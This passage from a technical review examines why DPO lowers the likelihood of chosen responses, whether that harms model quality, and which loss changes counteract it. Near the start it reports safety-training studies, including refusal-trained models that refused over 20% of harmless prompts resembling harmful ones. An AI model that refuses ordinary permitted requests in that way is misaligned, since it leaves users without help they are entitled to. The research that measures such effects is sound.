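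The large share of ties matters most. A developer who discarded them, or paired each refusal with a harmful response from another model, would avoid most of the pairs that caused the problem here. But ties become more common as models get safer, since a model that refuses 98% of unsafe prompts will almost always produce two refusals. Razin and colleagues note that developers who run several rounds of preference training also start each new round from a partly aligned model.

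*MCP Safety Training* (2025) started with models that seldom refused and had a better outcome. It tested them on attacks that look harmless and exploit the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to external tools. Before training, none of the models refused more than 25% of these attacks by the strictest measure, although they included Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, which had already had extensive safety training. The researchers then ran DPO on 4,410 preference pairs and reported gains in refusal, but they weren't satisfied with the results and turned to a further method. The gains show that DPO can teach refusal to models that seldom refuse. This doesn't contradict the SORRY-Bench result, because such models would produce few pairs in which both responses are refusals.

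SFT on refusals can also make models refuse more, as intended. Lu and colleagues trained three base models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts with safe refusals. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B then resisted more than 90% of harmful prompts, and Qwen2.5 1.5B more than 75%. The models also refused over 20% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. This side effect is the opposite of the one in the DPO experiment. Lu and colleagues attribute it to the similarity between the two kinds of prompt, using the same measure of influence between examples as Ren and Sutherland. Changes in a response's probability spread to similar examples, so training that makes refusals more likely can produce too many of them. DPO also makes dispreferred responses less likely, and that decrease can spread in the same way.

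Training a model only to refuse is also unlike most safety training. Lu and colleagues mixed in twenty ordinary examples for every refusal, and nobody has shown whether such a mixture would weaken the displacement that Razin and colleagues saw. Some developers no longer treat refusal as the main goal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares OpenAI's o3, which was trained to refuse, with GPT-5 Thinking, which was trained to be as helpful as safety allows. A lower refusal rate may be intended in a model like GPT-5 Thinking, so a developer would have to judge the content of its answers to detect catastrophic displacement.

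Newer training recipes can also hide the effect by including an SFT term from the start. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), which studies how preference training affects a model's other abilities, uses DPO with such a term. The term largely suppressed the fall in the chosen responses' likelihood, and the paper acknowledges not testing whether displacement would appear without the term.

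## Does a falling chosen likelihood make the model worse?

Researchers disagree about this. Many treat the fall as a defect that better methods should fix, because the chosen response is the better one in the pair and the probability it loses may go to worse responses. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, list Llama 3.1 and NVIDIA's Nemotron among the models whose developers added an SFT term, partly to keep the chosen response from becoming less likely.

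Others consider the fall harmless or even useful. A model doesn't need to reproduce the chosen response, and if it can write a better one, some probability has to move from the chosen response to the better one. Models often improve while their chosen responses become less likely, as the Baichuan models did when trained on their own answers. Tajwar and colleagues found that losses with a negative gradient generally do better than SFT on the chosen responses alone, even though the negative gradient sometimes makes those responses less likely.

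There is evidence on both sides, often because studies test different things. The likelihood of chosen responses might correlate with quality during a single training run but not across models trained with different losses, or on factual questions but not in open-ended chat. Even if the two were correlated in every setting, keeping the likelihood high might not improve the model.

### Different checkpoints of the same run

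Shi and colleagues trained two chat models, a closed one with 7 billion parameters and Cohere's Command R with 35 billion. They used DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, which stops separating the two responses once their log-probabilities differ by a set amount. Their hinge loss also has a term that favors keeping the chosen response above its reference probability. For each loss, they tried six values of its main hyperparameter. They trained on 62,600 UltraFeedback pairs and more than 100,000 pairs from a private dataset.

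During training, they measured the average per-token log-probability of the chosen responses in held-out pairs. They also had each model answer 433 varied prompts. A reward model scored these answers and those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and several other chat models, and they converted the differences in scores into win probabilities.

Under DPO and IPO, the win probability rose early in training and dropped later, especially after about 1,000 steps in runs where the gap between chosen and rejected responses had grown very large. The chosen responses became less likely during both periods, so a developer who stopped training as soon as their likelihood began to fall would have missed the improvement.

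Shi and colleagues attribute the early gains to diversity. They counted the distinct word sequences across a model's answers, corrected for length, and found that for any one loss, runs in which the chosen responses were less likely produced more varied answers. But variety kept increasing after quality had started to decline, so developers can't use it to decide when to stop either. They propose two other warning signs.

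One warning sign is a fall in the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens. Suppose the chosen token has a probability of 0.7 and two other tokens have 0.2 and 0.1, for an entropy of 1.16 bits. If the probabilities change to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the entropy rises to 1.52 bits, because the top two tokens are now equally likely. If the second token then climbs to 0.8 and leaves the others with 0.1 each, the entropy drops to 0.92 bits. The chosen token became less likely at both steps, but entropy fell only when another token took over. Under DPO and IPO, entropy often began to fall at about the same time as the win probability.

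The other sign is a fall in the combined probability of the ten most likely tokens. This happened with the hinge loss, where quality declined even as entropy kept rising. When the top ten tokens lose probability, the model samples unlikely tokens more often, and its answers can become erratic or even switch languages mid-answer.

Falling entropy fits the concentration on top tokens that Ren and Sutherland observed under DPO. But a model also becomes more certain when it has learned a better answer, so falling entropy doesn't show that the token gaining probability is bad. The evidence that entropy signals a decline in performance is that the two curves turn at the same time. Shi and colleagues suggest stopping once entropy falls below some threshold, but they don't say what it should be, and a useful value may well differ between models.

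### Different losses and settings

Shi and colleagues also plotted win probability against the likelihood of chosen responses for all three losses together, with one point for every 500 steps. A curve with one bend fitted the data much better than a straight line, with an error 24% lower for the 7B model and 26% lower for the 35B one. The best models were usually in the middle of the likelihood range. Making the chosen responses as likely as possible and the rejected ones as unlikely as possible didn't give the best results.

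Answer length doesn't explain this. Its correlation with the likelihood of chosen responses was −0.11 for the smaller model and 0.20 for the larger one, and neither was statistically significant.

Training time might explain the peak in the middle of the plot, though. The plot mixes checkpoints from the same run with checkpoints from different runs. Under DPO, the chosen responses are still likely at early checkpoints, when the model has had little training, and unlikely at late ones, when it may have had too much. Quality would therefore peak in the middle even if likelihood had no effect on it. Comparing loss functions after the same number of steps, or at the same distance from the reference model, would better test whether likelihood predicts which loss function works best.

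The results are still hard to reconcile with a simple rule that a higher chosen likelihood is better. Mistral was another exception in Im and colleagues' results. Its scores improved under their loss, even though the likelihood of its worst-affected tokens fell further than under DPO.

### Questions with one right answer

Shi and colleagues tested their UltraFeedback models on factual questions, 3,610 from Natural Questions and 7,993 from TriviaQA. Models that assigned higher likelihood to the chosen responses answered better, which is much closer to what the defect view predicts.

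The score was F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer and so penalises extra words. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "It was Paris" has an F1 of 0.5. Preference training could lower F1 just by making answers wordier. To check for this, the researchers also had GPT-4o judge the answers. GPT-4o's scores were higher but followed a similar trend, so wording alone can't explain the trend.

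Shi and colleagues interpret the result as better memorisation of facts. But the chosen responses come from UltraFeedback and mostly don't contain the answers to these trivia questions, so their likelihood can't directly affect the score. A model that keeps them likely may have changed less during training and retained more of what it had already learned.

Tasks with one right answer might differ from open-ended chat for a more direct reason. A request for a birthday poem has many good responses, so a chosen poem can lose nearly all its probability without the model getting worse. Correct solutions to a maths problem can also vary in wording, but they all have to reach the same answer. Suppose a model has written everything up to the final number and gives the correct one a probability of 0.6. If training lowers this to 0.4, the lost 0.2 must go to wrong numbers or to a continuation that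 delays the answer.

Even in maths, the effect of a fall depends on where in the response it occurs. If probability moves from "so" to "therefore", the chosen solution becomes less likely but the answer doesn't change. The total log-probability of the solution doesn't distinguish this from a fall in the probability of the answer itself. Tracking the probability of the answer tokens separately, or just measuring how often the model gets the answer right, would be more informative.

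Experiments with maths give mixed evidence. DPO made the chosen solutions less likely on MetaMath, where Xie and colleagues got better scores from other losses. It did the same in the on-policy Baichuan runs, but those models improved. The similarity of the two solutions in each pair could matter. They are nearly identical in MetaMath, while Baichuan's were separate attempts at the same problem.

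A refusal can be worded in many ways, but a judge classifies each response only as a refusal or not. A chosen refusal can therefore become less likely without the model refusing less often, as happened when Razin and colleagues filtered their data.

### When likelihood and scores rise together

Papers that propose a new loss often report that it keeps the chosen response likely and also improves benchmark scores. The new loss usually changes other things that could improve the scores on their own, so these results don't show that keeping the chosen response likely caused the improvement.

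A weaker push on the rejected response makes the chosen response's likelihood fall less, but it also keeps the model closer to the reference model, so the model may forget less or repeat itself less. An SFT term raises the likelihood of chosen responses by training on more good examples, which can teach the model something even if DPO would not have lowered their likelihood. A new loss also often works best at a different learning rate, so the two models being compared may have had very different amounts of training.

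An experiment can't change only the likelihood of chosen responses, because changing it requires changing the model's weights, which affects other outputs too. The best alternative is to change the likelihood in several ways and by several amounts, and check whether the model's quality changes with it.

Shi and colleagues added an SFT term with four different weights to DPO with three values of beta. The term barely affected performance in settings where it barely affected the likelihood of chosen responses. When it did raise that likelihood, the model's win probability could still get worse. They conclude that developers can use the term to regulate likelihood, but can also raise likelihood too far.

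This is good evidence that preventing the fall doesn't always help. It is weaker evidence that the SFT term works by raising the likelihood of chosen responses, because a term too weak to change the likelihood of the responses it trains on is probably too weak to have much other effect.

### Training with only half of the loss

Wang and colleagues intervened more drastically by removing one part of the DPO loss at a time. The negative part had sometimes moved the model away from its eventual responses early in training, and the positive part had done so later. They wanted to know whether each part was harmful at that stage, in which case removing it then should help.

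They used Pythia 2.8B and Qwen3 1.7B, both given SFT on UltraChat before DPO on UltraFeedback. In one version, they trained from the start with only the positive part, for up to 3,000 steps with Pythia and 120 with Qwen. In the other, they continued training ordinary DPO checkpoints from steps 6,000 and 180 with only the negative part. GPT-5.5 then compared the models' answers on AlpacaEval with those of the SFT model.

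Both changes lowered the win rate. Wang and colleagues infer that each part usefully restrains the other, even while moving the model away from the responses it will eventually write.

The early result counts against the idea that the chosen response's likelihood matters most. Training with only the positive part is close to SFT on the chosen responses, so it should make them more likely than DPO does, yet the models did worse. The later result fits the opposite view, because continuing with only the negative part removes the term that raises the chosen response's likelihood. But Wang and colleagues didn't report the likelihood of chosen responses in either version, so this interpretation assumes that the two parts of the loss had their usual effects.

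They also tried a gradual version, controlled DPO, which starts with only the positive part at twice its normal weight, then shifts the weight step by step to the negative part until only that remains. The schedules differ in when the shift begins and ends. With Qwen3 1.7B, alternatives to the schedule they selected had win rates between 83.56% and 87.91%, compared with 72.14% for ordinary DPO. With Llama 3 8B, the range was 69.54% to 77.52%, compared with 67.10%.

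If the chosen response needed protection throughout training, a schedule that ends by removing that protection should do badly. The schedule selected for Llama dropped the positive part entirely from step 60. However, the researchers also used a separate set of prompts to select which checkpoint to evaluate, so the reported model may have had little training after step 60.

These gains are also hard to reconcile with the ablations, in which positive-only training at the start and negative-only training at the end each lowered the win rate. The ablations differed in that they tested each stage separately and didn't double the weight of the remaining part. Perhaps a positive-only start produces a worse model at step 3,000 but a better starting point for the rest of training. The win rates also aren't corrected for length, so longer answers may account for some of the gain.

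### Reward calibration

In *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the most direct recent attempt to stop the chosen response's likelihood from falling and measure the consequences. They describe three ways the margin can grow: both responses become more likely, both become less likely, or the rejected one becomes less likely while the chosen one holds steady or becomes more likely. They aim for the third, which they consider a natural goal after SFT, though not always the best one.

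Their analysis extends the gradient condition of Yuan and colleagues to losses that give the two responses different weights. Any loss that depends only on the two log-probabilities moves the weights in the direction

$$d^+ g^+ - d^- g^-$$

where g⁺ and g⁻ are the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities, as before. The loss affects the update only through the numbers d⁺ and d⁻. In DPO they are always equal, so their ratio is 1. Other losses set them separately. One called DIL-BCE bases d⁺ only on how far the chosen response has moved from the reference model, and d⁻ only on how far the rejected one has moved. In the earlier example, where the chosen response's log-probability fell by 20 and the rejected one's by 80, DPO would have almost stopped training on the pair. DIL-BCE would still pull the chosen response up at nearly full strength and hardly push the rejected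 one at all.

If the cosine ρ between the two gradients is positive, the chosen response doesn't fall and the rejected one doesn't rise as long as

$$\rho\,\frac{\|g^-\|}{\|g^+\|} \;\le\; \frac{d^+}{d^-} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|g^-\|}{\|g^+\|}$$

Chen and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. Both responses become less likely below the band and more likely above it. The table applies the band to the three cases from the discussion of similarity.

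| Length of g⁺ | Length of g⁻ | Cosine | Band | Result with DPO's ratio of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.33 to 8.33 | Chosen rises, rejected falls |
| 3 | 5 | 0.8 | 1.33 to 2.08 | Both fall |
| 5 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.48 to 0.75 | Both rise |

The more closely the gradients align, the narrower the band becomes, and it shrinks to a single point when they are parallel.

Reward calibration (RC) moves the ratio to ‖g⁻‖/‖g⁺‖, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. It multiplies d⁺ by a factor and divides d⁻ by the same factor, without changing the loss value. Computing the full gradients for every pair would be slow, so Chen and colleagues estimate their lengths from the last trainable layer and average the estimates over recent steps. With Mistral 7B, this added less than half an hour to an eleven-hour run.

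They trained models on UltraFeedback with up to nine losses, each with and without RC. DPO's ratio was often below the band, and both responses became less likely. With RC, the ratio stayed inside the band more of the time, and the chosen responses more often kept their likelihood. RC doesn't guarantee this, because the band describes a single small step. With Mistral and CPO, a loss that includes an SFT term, both responses still became less likely for short periods.

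The table shows average scores across six tests of knowledge and reasoning for Mistral and Qwen, and four for Pythia. DDRO is another loss with separate terms for the chosen and rejected responses.

| Model and loss | Without RC | With RC |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, DPO, one epoch | 24.26 | 36.44 |
| Mistral 7B, DPO, two epochs | 36.84 | 36.93 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, DPO | 44.80 | 45.28 |
| Pythia 2.8B, DPO | 26.91 | 28.77 |
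| Pythia 2.8B, CPO | 29.17 | 29.53 |
| Pythia 2.8B, DDRO | 29.63 | 28.28 |

The 12-point gain from RC for Mistral disappears after a second epoch. After one epoch of DPO without RC, the model did no better than guessing on the science questions in ARC, yet it scored 37.60 on GSM8K, about as high as the other Mistral models. DDRO without RC had the same scores as DPO on three of the six tests, to two decimal places, and two different losses are unlikely to damage a model in exactly the same way. A numerical or evaluation error seems a more plausible cause of the low scores than displacement, so the result shouldn't count for much in either direction.

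The other Mistral runs all scored within about a point of Chen and colleagues' baseline of 36.13, so these tests barely measure the effect of preference training. Qwen's gain of 0.48 is smaller than the standard error on most of the individual tests.

The Pythia results are the most informative, and they are what we would expect if the fall in chosen likelihood were harmful. Without RC, the four losses that clearly made the chosen responses less likely (DPO, IPO, SimPO and a token-weighted version of DPO) had average scores between 26.5 and 27.1, while the other five had scores between 27.4 and 29.6. RC raised the first four by 1.3 to 2.3 points. For DPO, the gain was similar with five amounts of averaging, so it probably didn't depend on a lucky setting.

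But DDRO without RC had the highest score of all, and Chen and colleagues give it as an example of a run outside the band. Adding RC lowered its score by 1.35 points. The ranking of losses also doesn't carry over to Qwen, where DIL-BCE had the lowest score without RC, 43.72, although it kept the likelihood of chosen responses fairly stable.

Chen and colleagues also tested open-ended answers from Pythia on AlpacaEval 2, with DeepSeek V3.2 as the judge. DPO with RC had a win rate of 70.56% against the baseline, and the result was similar with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. For DIL-BCE, where the likelihood of chosen responses had fallen less to begin with, the win rate was 51.43%. RC helped much more where that likelihood had been falling, which is the best evidence here that preventing the fall can help in chat.

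RC's improvement over DPO could still come from either of two changes, because RC raises the chosen response's likelihood and also weakens the push on the rejected response. In the middle row of the band table, DPO lowers the chosen response's log-probability by 3 units and the rejected one's by 13, in units of the step size. RC raises the chosen response's log-probability by 2.3 units and lowers the rejected one's by only 3.9. Ordinary DPO with its learning rate cut to 30% of its original value would lower the rejected response's log-probability by the same 3.9 units at that step, while the chosen one's would still fall by 0.9. Comparing that run with RC would help separate the two explanations.

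## Can a changed loss keep the chosen response likely?

Changing the loss has kept the chosen response likely in most experiments, but this hasn't reliably made the model better. Researchers have added an SFT term to the DPO loss, penalised drops in the chosen response's likelihood, set a separate target for each response, reduced how strongly the loss lowers the rejected response's likelihood, and replaced the KL divergence in DPO's derivation. In every training step, DPO gives equal weight to raising the chosen response's log-probability and lowering the rejected response's. Most of these changes alter those two weights.

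### Adding an SFT term

The simplest remedy is to run SFT on the chosen response at the same time as DPO:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y^+|}\,\ln \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$$

Here |y⁺| is the number of tokens in the chosen response, and α sets the strength of the SFT term. This term pulls the chosen log-probability up with a constant weight a = α/|y⁺|, while DPO's weight, w = β(1 − σ(m)), shrinks as the margin m grows.

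How large α must be depends on how much the gradients of the two responses overlap. By the gradient condition, the chosen response doesn't become less likely as long as

$$\frac{a}{w} \;\ge\; \rho\,\frac{\|g^-\|}{\|g^+\|} - 1$$

where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. The table gives the smallest sufficient α for a chosen response of 100 tokens, with beta at 0.1.

| Length of g⁺ | Length of g⁻ | Cosine | Smallest a/w | Smallest α at margin 0 | Smallest α at margin 3 |
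|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 1.7 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 7.0 | 0.66 |

In the middle row, an α of 1 is too small at first but large enough once the margin passes about 0.85, so the chosen response's likelihood would fall early in training and then recover.

When the overlap is large enough for DPO to lower the chosen response's log-probability, the SFT term narrows the margin, because it raises the rejected response's log-probability even more than the chosen one's. If the gradients in the middle row kept their lengths and angle, the margin would stop growing at about 3.5 with an α of 1, but would keep growing under DPO alone.

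Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known ablation of this term in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. They started from Llama 2 70B Chat, sampled 30 solutions to each GSM8K problem, and paired those that reached the right answer with those that didn't. This gave about 55,000 to 60,000 pairs, on which they trained with α at 1 and beta at 0.1. They did much the same for the science questions in ARC-Challenge and the competition problems in MATH. The table gives test accuracy in per cent after one round of training.

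| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

On GSM8K, the chosen solutions became less likely under DPO and more likely when an SFT term was added to the loss. Running SFT before DPO didn't have the same effect as adding the term, and the chosen solutions' likelihood fell even more. The margin between chosen and rejected solutions kept growing in every case, so the narrowing effect was too weak to matter there.

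Pang and colleagues suggest that preventing the fall may explain the better accuracy. The other two tests, ARC and MATH, make this doubtful, because the chosen solutions there became slightly more likely even under plain DPO. The SFT term still added 5.3 points on MATH, and SFT alone achieved most of that gain. The term may instead help because it trains the model on correct solutions. On GSM8K, though, the combination beat both SFT and DPO by a wide margin, so the two parts of the loss seem to complement each other. One reason could be that SFT alone made the wrong solutions almost as likely as the correct ones, while the combined loss made the wrong ones less likely.

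Because the model generated most of its own training pairs, both responses started out fairly likely. Pang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the term is needed when the pairs come from other models. NVIDIA used the SFT term with such pairs, and its *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) says the term keeps the model from drifting away from them. Meta gave the term a weight of 0.2 in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), partly to preserve formatting.

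The term has since become a standard option. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows how to enable it in TRL, a widely used training library, with equal weights for DPO and SFT. The guide gives a different reason for including the term, which is that DPO can teach a model to tell correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning without teaching it to produce correct reasoning. Developers keep the term in their recipes, which suggests that they find it useful but doesn't show how much it contributes to a model's quality.

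### Penalising only a fall

An SFT term keeps pulling even when the chosen response is already more likely than it was at the start. Pal and colleagues' DPO-Positive acts only when the chosen response has dropped below its reference probability:

$$\ell = -\ln\sigma\big(m - \lambda\,\max(0,\; -\hat r(x,y^+))\big)$$

If the chosen response's implicit reward is zero or positive, the penalty is zero and the loss is the same as DPO's. If the reward is negative, the weight on the chosen response becomes 1 + λ times the weight on the rejected one. In the earlier example, where the chosen log-probability fell by 20 and the rejected one by 80, a λ of 5 lowers the margin from 6 to −4. The loss is then about 4.02 instead of 0.0025, far above its starting value of 0.693, so training would make the chosen response more likely again.

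The penalty discourages displacement but doesn't rule it out. The loss for a pair can still end below 0.693 if the rejected response falls more than 1 + λ times as far as the chosen one. For example, if λ is 5 and the chosen response loses 20 units, the rejected one must lose more than 120. A larger λ makes this less likely. MinorDPO does rule out displacement on the training pairs.

Pal and colleagues used DPO-Positive to train Smaug-72B, the first open model to average more than 80% on the six tests of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. They built their preference pairs from ARC, HellaSwag and MetaMath. ARC and HellaSwag are also leaderboard tests, and MetaMath draws on the training problems of a third, GSM8K, so a high leaderboard score is weak evidence of performance on other tasks. They also report that DPO-Positive beat DPO on MT-Bench, which is unrelated to those datasets. In Xie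 and colleagues' comparison on MetaMath, DPO-Positive had the best GSM8K score less often than MinorDPO.

### Giving each response its own target

DPO, even with the DPO-Positive penalty, compares the chosen response with the rejected one. Other losses score each response against a fixed point.

Chen and colleagues derived noise contrastive alignment (NCA) from a guessing game. Someone sees a response and has to guess whether it came from the reference model or from the ideal policy that RLHF aims for. Training a model to win this game gives the following loss for a preference pair:

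$$\ell = -\ln\sigma(\hat r^+) - \tfrac12\ln\sigma(-\hat r^+) - \tfrac12\ln\sigma(-\hat r^-)$$

where r̂⁺ and r̂⁻ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. The first term raises the chosen response and the second holds it back. They balance when r̂⁺ is ln 2, or about 0.69. With beta at 0.1, this target is 6.9 units of log-probability above the reference model, which makes the response about 1,000 times as likely. The third term lowers the rejected response, with a weight that fades as the response becomes unlikely.

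The chosen responses became more likely under NCA. The researchers compared NCA with DPO on UltraInteract, a dataset of preference pairs for reasoning, and averaged the results of eight tests of maths, coding and general reasoning.

| Model | After SFT | DPO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

The two rows probably show different benefits of NCA. Mixtral had already been through SFT on UltraInteract's preferred solutions. NCA raised its score by only 1.6 points while DPO lowered it by 6.2, so NCA's main benefit there was avoiding DPO's loss. Mistral hadn't had that SFT, so much of NCA's 10-point advantage over DPO could come from the model learning the solutions for the first time, as it would with an SFT term.

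NCA did slightly worse than DPO in general chat. Trained on pairs from UltraFeedback, it scored 73.2 on MT-Bench (on a scale of 100) and 89.9 on AlpacaEval, against 73.8 and 90.7 for DPO. InfoNCA extends DPO to all four of UltraFeedback's responses per prompt. Likelihoods fall under InfoNCA as they do under DPO, yet it beat the four-response version of NCA by 76.3 to 75.2 on MT-Bench and by 92.4 to 90.3 on AlpacaEval. However, NCA was less sensitive to its settings, while DPO sometimes collapsed.

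Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) set explicit targets in *Cal-DPO*. They add this penalty to a contrastive loss like DPO's:

$$\Big(\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \Big(\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)} + \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With beta at 0.1, Cal-DPO's target is for the chosen response to gain 5 units of log-probability and for the rejected one to lose 5. The penalty pushes each response towards its target from either side, and pushes harder the further away the response is. If the chosen response had fallen by 20 and the rejected one by 80, the penalty would raise both. It also limits the margin, since pushing the rejected response further down eventually adds more to the penalty than it takes off the rest of the loss. Xiao and colleagues report that Cal-DPO kept the implicit reward of the chosen responses positive and improved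 on DPO's benchmark scores.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* proposes two losses, because the right direction for the chosen response depends on whether it is better than what the model already writes. If it is better, developers should use APO-zero:

$$\ell = -\sigma(\hat r^+) + \sigma(\hat r^-)$$

This raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one, and both weights fade as the responses move away from the reference model. If the model already writes better responses than the chosen one, developers should use APO-down:

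$$\ell = \sigma(\hat r^+) - \sigma(\hat r^+ - \hat r^-)$$

APO-down widens the margin and, by design, makes both responses less likely. Its weight on the chosen response is zero at the start of training, and as the margin grows, the loss starts to lower that response's likelihood.

The paper's best result came from using APO-zero to train Llama 3 8B Instruct on pairs of its own answers and versions that GPT-4 Turbo had slightly improved. The model's score on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions, rose by 7.65 points. The chosen responses were built to be better than the model's own, so the experiment suits APO-zero but can't show how the method would do on ordinary data. Hugging Face later used anchored preference optimization for SmolLM 3, one of the 2025 models on Lambert's list.

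### Weakening the push on the rejected response

Yang and colleagues make a smaller change in DPO-Shift. They multiply the rejected response's implicit reward by a number f, usually between 0.5 and 1:

$$\ell = -\ln\sigma\big(\hat r^+ - f\,\hat r^-\big)$$

The push on the rejected response is then f times the pull on the chosen one. If the chosen response's gradient has length 3, the rejected response's has length 5, and their cosine is 0.8, f must be 0.75 or less to keep the chosen response from becoming less likely at that step. A value closer to 1 can still make a difference over a whole run, because a fall in likelihood that both responses share now increases the loss. With f at 0.95 and beta at 0.1, a fall of 200 in both log-likelihoods lowers the number inside the sigmoid by 1. Even an f of 0.99 visibly raised the likelihood of chosen responses in the UltraFeedback test set.

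The table shows how these losses differ for the pair whose log-probabilities have fallen by 20 and 80, assuming that beta is 0.1 and both responses have 100 tokens.

| Loss | Weight raising the chosen response | Weight lowering the rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |
| DPO with an SFT term, α = 1 | 0.010 | 0.00025 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | 0.59 | 0.098 |
| NCA | 0.082 | 0.00002 |
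| APO-zero | 0.011 | 0.00003 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | 0.00037 | 0.00035 |

DPO-Shift would barely help a pair already in this state, so it has to work by preventing pairs from reaching it. The other changed losses would all restore the chosen response's likelihood.

Yang and colleagues prove that lowering f can make the chosen response more likely but shrink the margin. A DPO-Shift step leaves the chosen response more likely than a DPO step does if the two responses' gradients have a positive inner product, which was true for 71.4% of test pairs. It also leaves a smaller margin if that inner product is less than the squared length of the rejected response's gradient, which was true for 81.7%. In their experiments with Llama 3 8B, a smaller f made the chosen responses more likely, but the implicit reward ranked fewer test pairs correctly. This accuracy hardly changed with f at 0.9 or 0.95.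 With f at 1.05, which strengthens the push down on the rejected response, the model soon wrote unreadable text.

They also varied f in small steps and measured quality on MT-Bench. Few other experiments show what happens as the chosen response becomes steadily more likely.

| f | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
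| 0.7 | 6.50 | 6.58 |
| 0.6 | 6.17 | 6.33 |
| 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |

The lowest values of f, which raise the chosen likelihood most, gave the worst models. When f is near 1, the differences are small and inconsistent. Of 16 settings, including some in which f changed during training, seven beat DPO on Llama and three did on Qwen. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, and picking the best of 16 settings would favour DPO-Shift even if the method made no difference. The results are good evidence that a developer can make the chosen response more likely while keeping much of DPO's quality, but weak evidence that raising this likelihood improves the model.

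Huang and colleagues let the multiplier adapt during training. Their method, ACPO, sets a target for the margin that grows with the length of the two responses, τ = 0.1 × (|y⁺| + |y⁻|), and uses

$$\ell = -\ln\sigma\big(\hat r^+ - \hat\alpha\,\hat r^-\big), \qquad \hat\alpha = \frac{\hat r^+ - \tau}{\hat r^-}$$

Training treats α̂ as a constant when computing the gradient and keeps it between 0.3 and 0.95. While the margin is well below its target, α̂ stays at 0.95 and ACPO behaves exactly like DPO-Shift with that value. Once the margin passes the target, α̂ falls and the push on the rejected response weakens. For example, if τ is 20, r̂⁺ is 10 and r̂⁻ is −20, then α̂ is 0.5.

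For long responses, this adjustment may start too late to have much effect. When α̂ is between its limits, the number inside the sigmoid equals τ. For two responses of 100 tokens each, τ is 20, and the factor 1 − σ(20) has already reduced the update to about two billionths of its maximum. The adjustment should therefore matter mainly for short answers, which the training data included. But Huang and colleagues compute α̂ for a whole batch at a time, so it could also affect pairs whose margins are smaller than those in the rest of the batch.

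The ACPO experiments compare several losses on the same InternVL3 models and data. For the 14B model, the implicit reward of the chosen responses ended near +10 under ACPO, compared with +2 under DPO. DPO-Shift achieved about half of ACPO's gain, and IPO hardly changed the reward. ACPO also ended with a larger margin than DPO, about 30 compared with 27.

POPE tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in an image, and OCRBench v2 tests how well it reads text in images. β-DPO adjusts beta from batch to batch.

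| Loss | POPE, 14B | POPE, 8B | OCRBench v2 (English), 14B | OCRBench v2 (English), 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.48 | 88.80 | 0.456 | 0.464 |
| DPO | 86.89 | 86.85 | 0.479 | 0.462 |
| IPO | 88.71 | 85.57 | 0.460 | 0.477 |
| SimPO | 87.81 | 83.26 | 0.477 | 0.449 |
| β-DPO | 87.23 | 79.99 | 0.478 | 0.445 |
| DPO-Shift | 89.00 | 86.87 | 0.467 | 0.461 |
| ACPO | 89.22 | 89.32 | 0.485 | 0.480 |

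ACPO had the best score in every column, but the other losses' scores don't follow the order of their chosen likelihoods. With the 14B model, DPO-Shift kept the chosen responses more likely than DPO did, and scored higher on POPE but lower on OCRBench. IPO barely changed the likelihood of the chosen responses and beat DPO on POPE by almost two points, so a loss may do well on that test just by changing the model less. The preference data are private, which makes the results hard to check.

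Huang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues also asked a language model to compare outputs, and each group's own method won most comparisons. But both groups gave the model the chosen response as a reference answer and asked it to consider how close each output was to that answer. This test favors a loss that keeps the chosen response likely.

### Replacing the KL divergence

The remedies so far adjust the DPO loss directly. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* goes back to the RLHF objective and replaces its KL penalty with an f-divergence:

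$$D_f(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, f(t_y), \qquad t_y = \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The function f sets the penalty for making a response t times as likely as before. The KL divergence corresponds to f(t) = t ln t. For a suitable f, the same derivation that leads to DPO gives

$$\ell = -\ln\sigma\big(\beta f'(t^+) - \beta f'(t^-)\big)$$

The paper proves that f doesn't have to be convex, although earlier work had required it. If the slope f′(t) has a limit as t approaches zero, the derivation works if and only if that limit is minus infinity. The derivation requires the best policy to give every response nonzero probability, and this condition ensures that it does.

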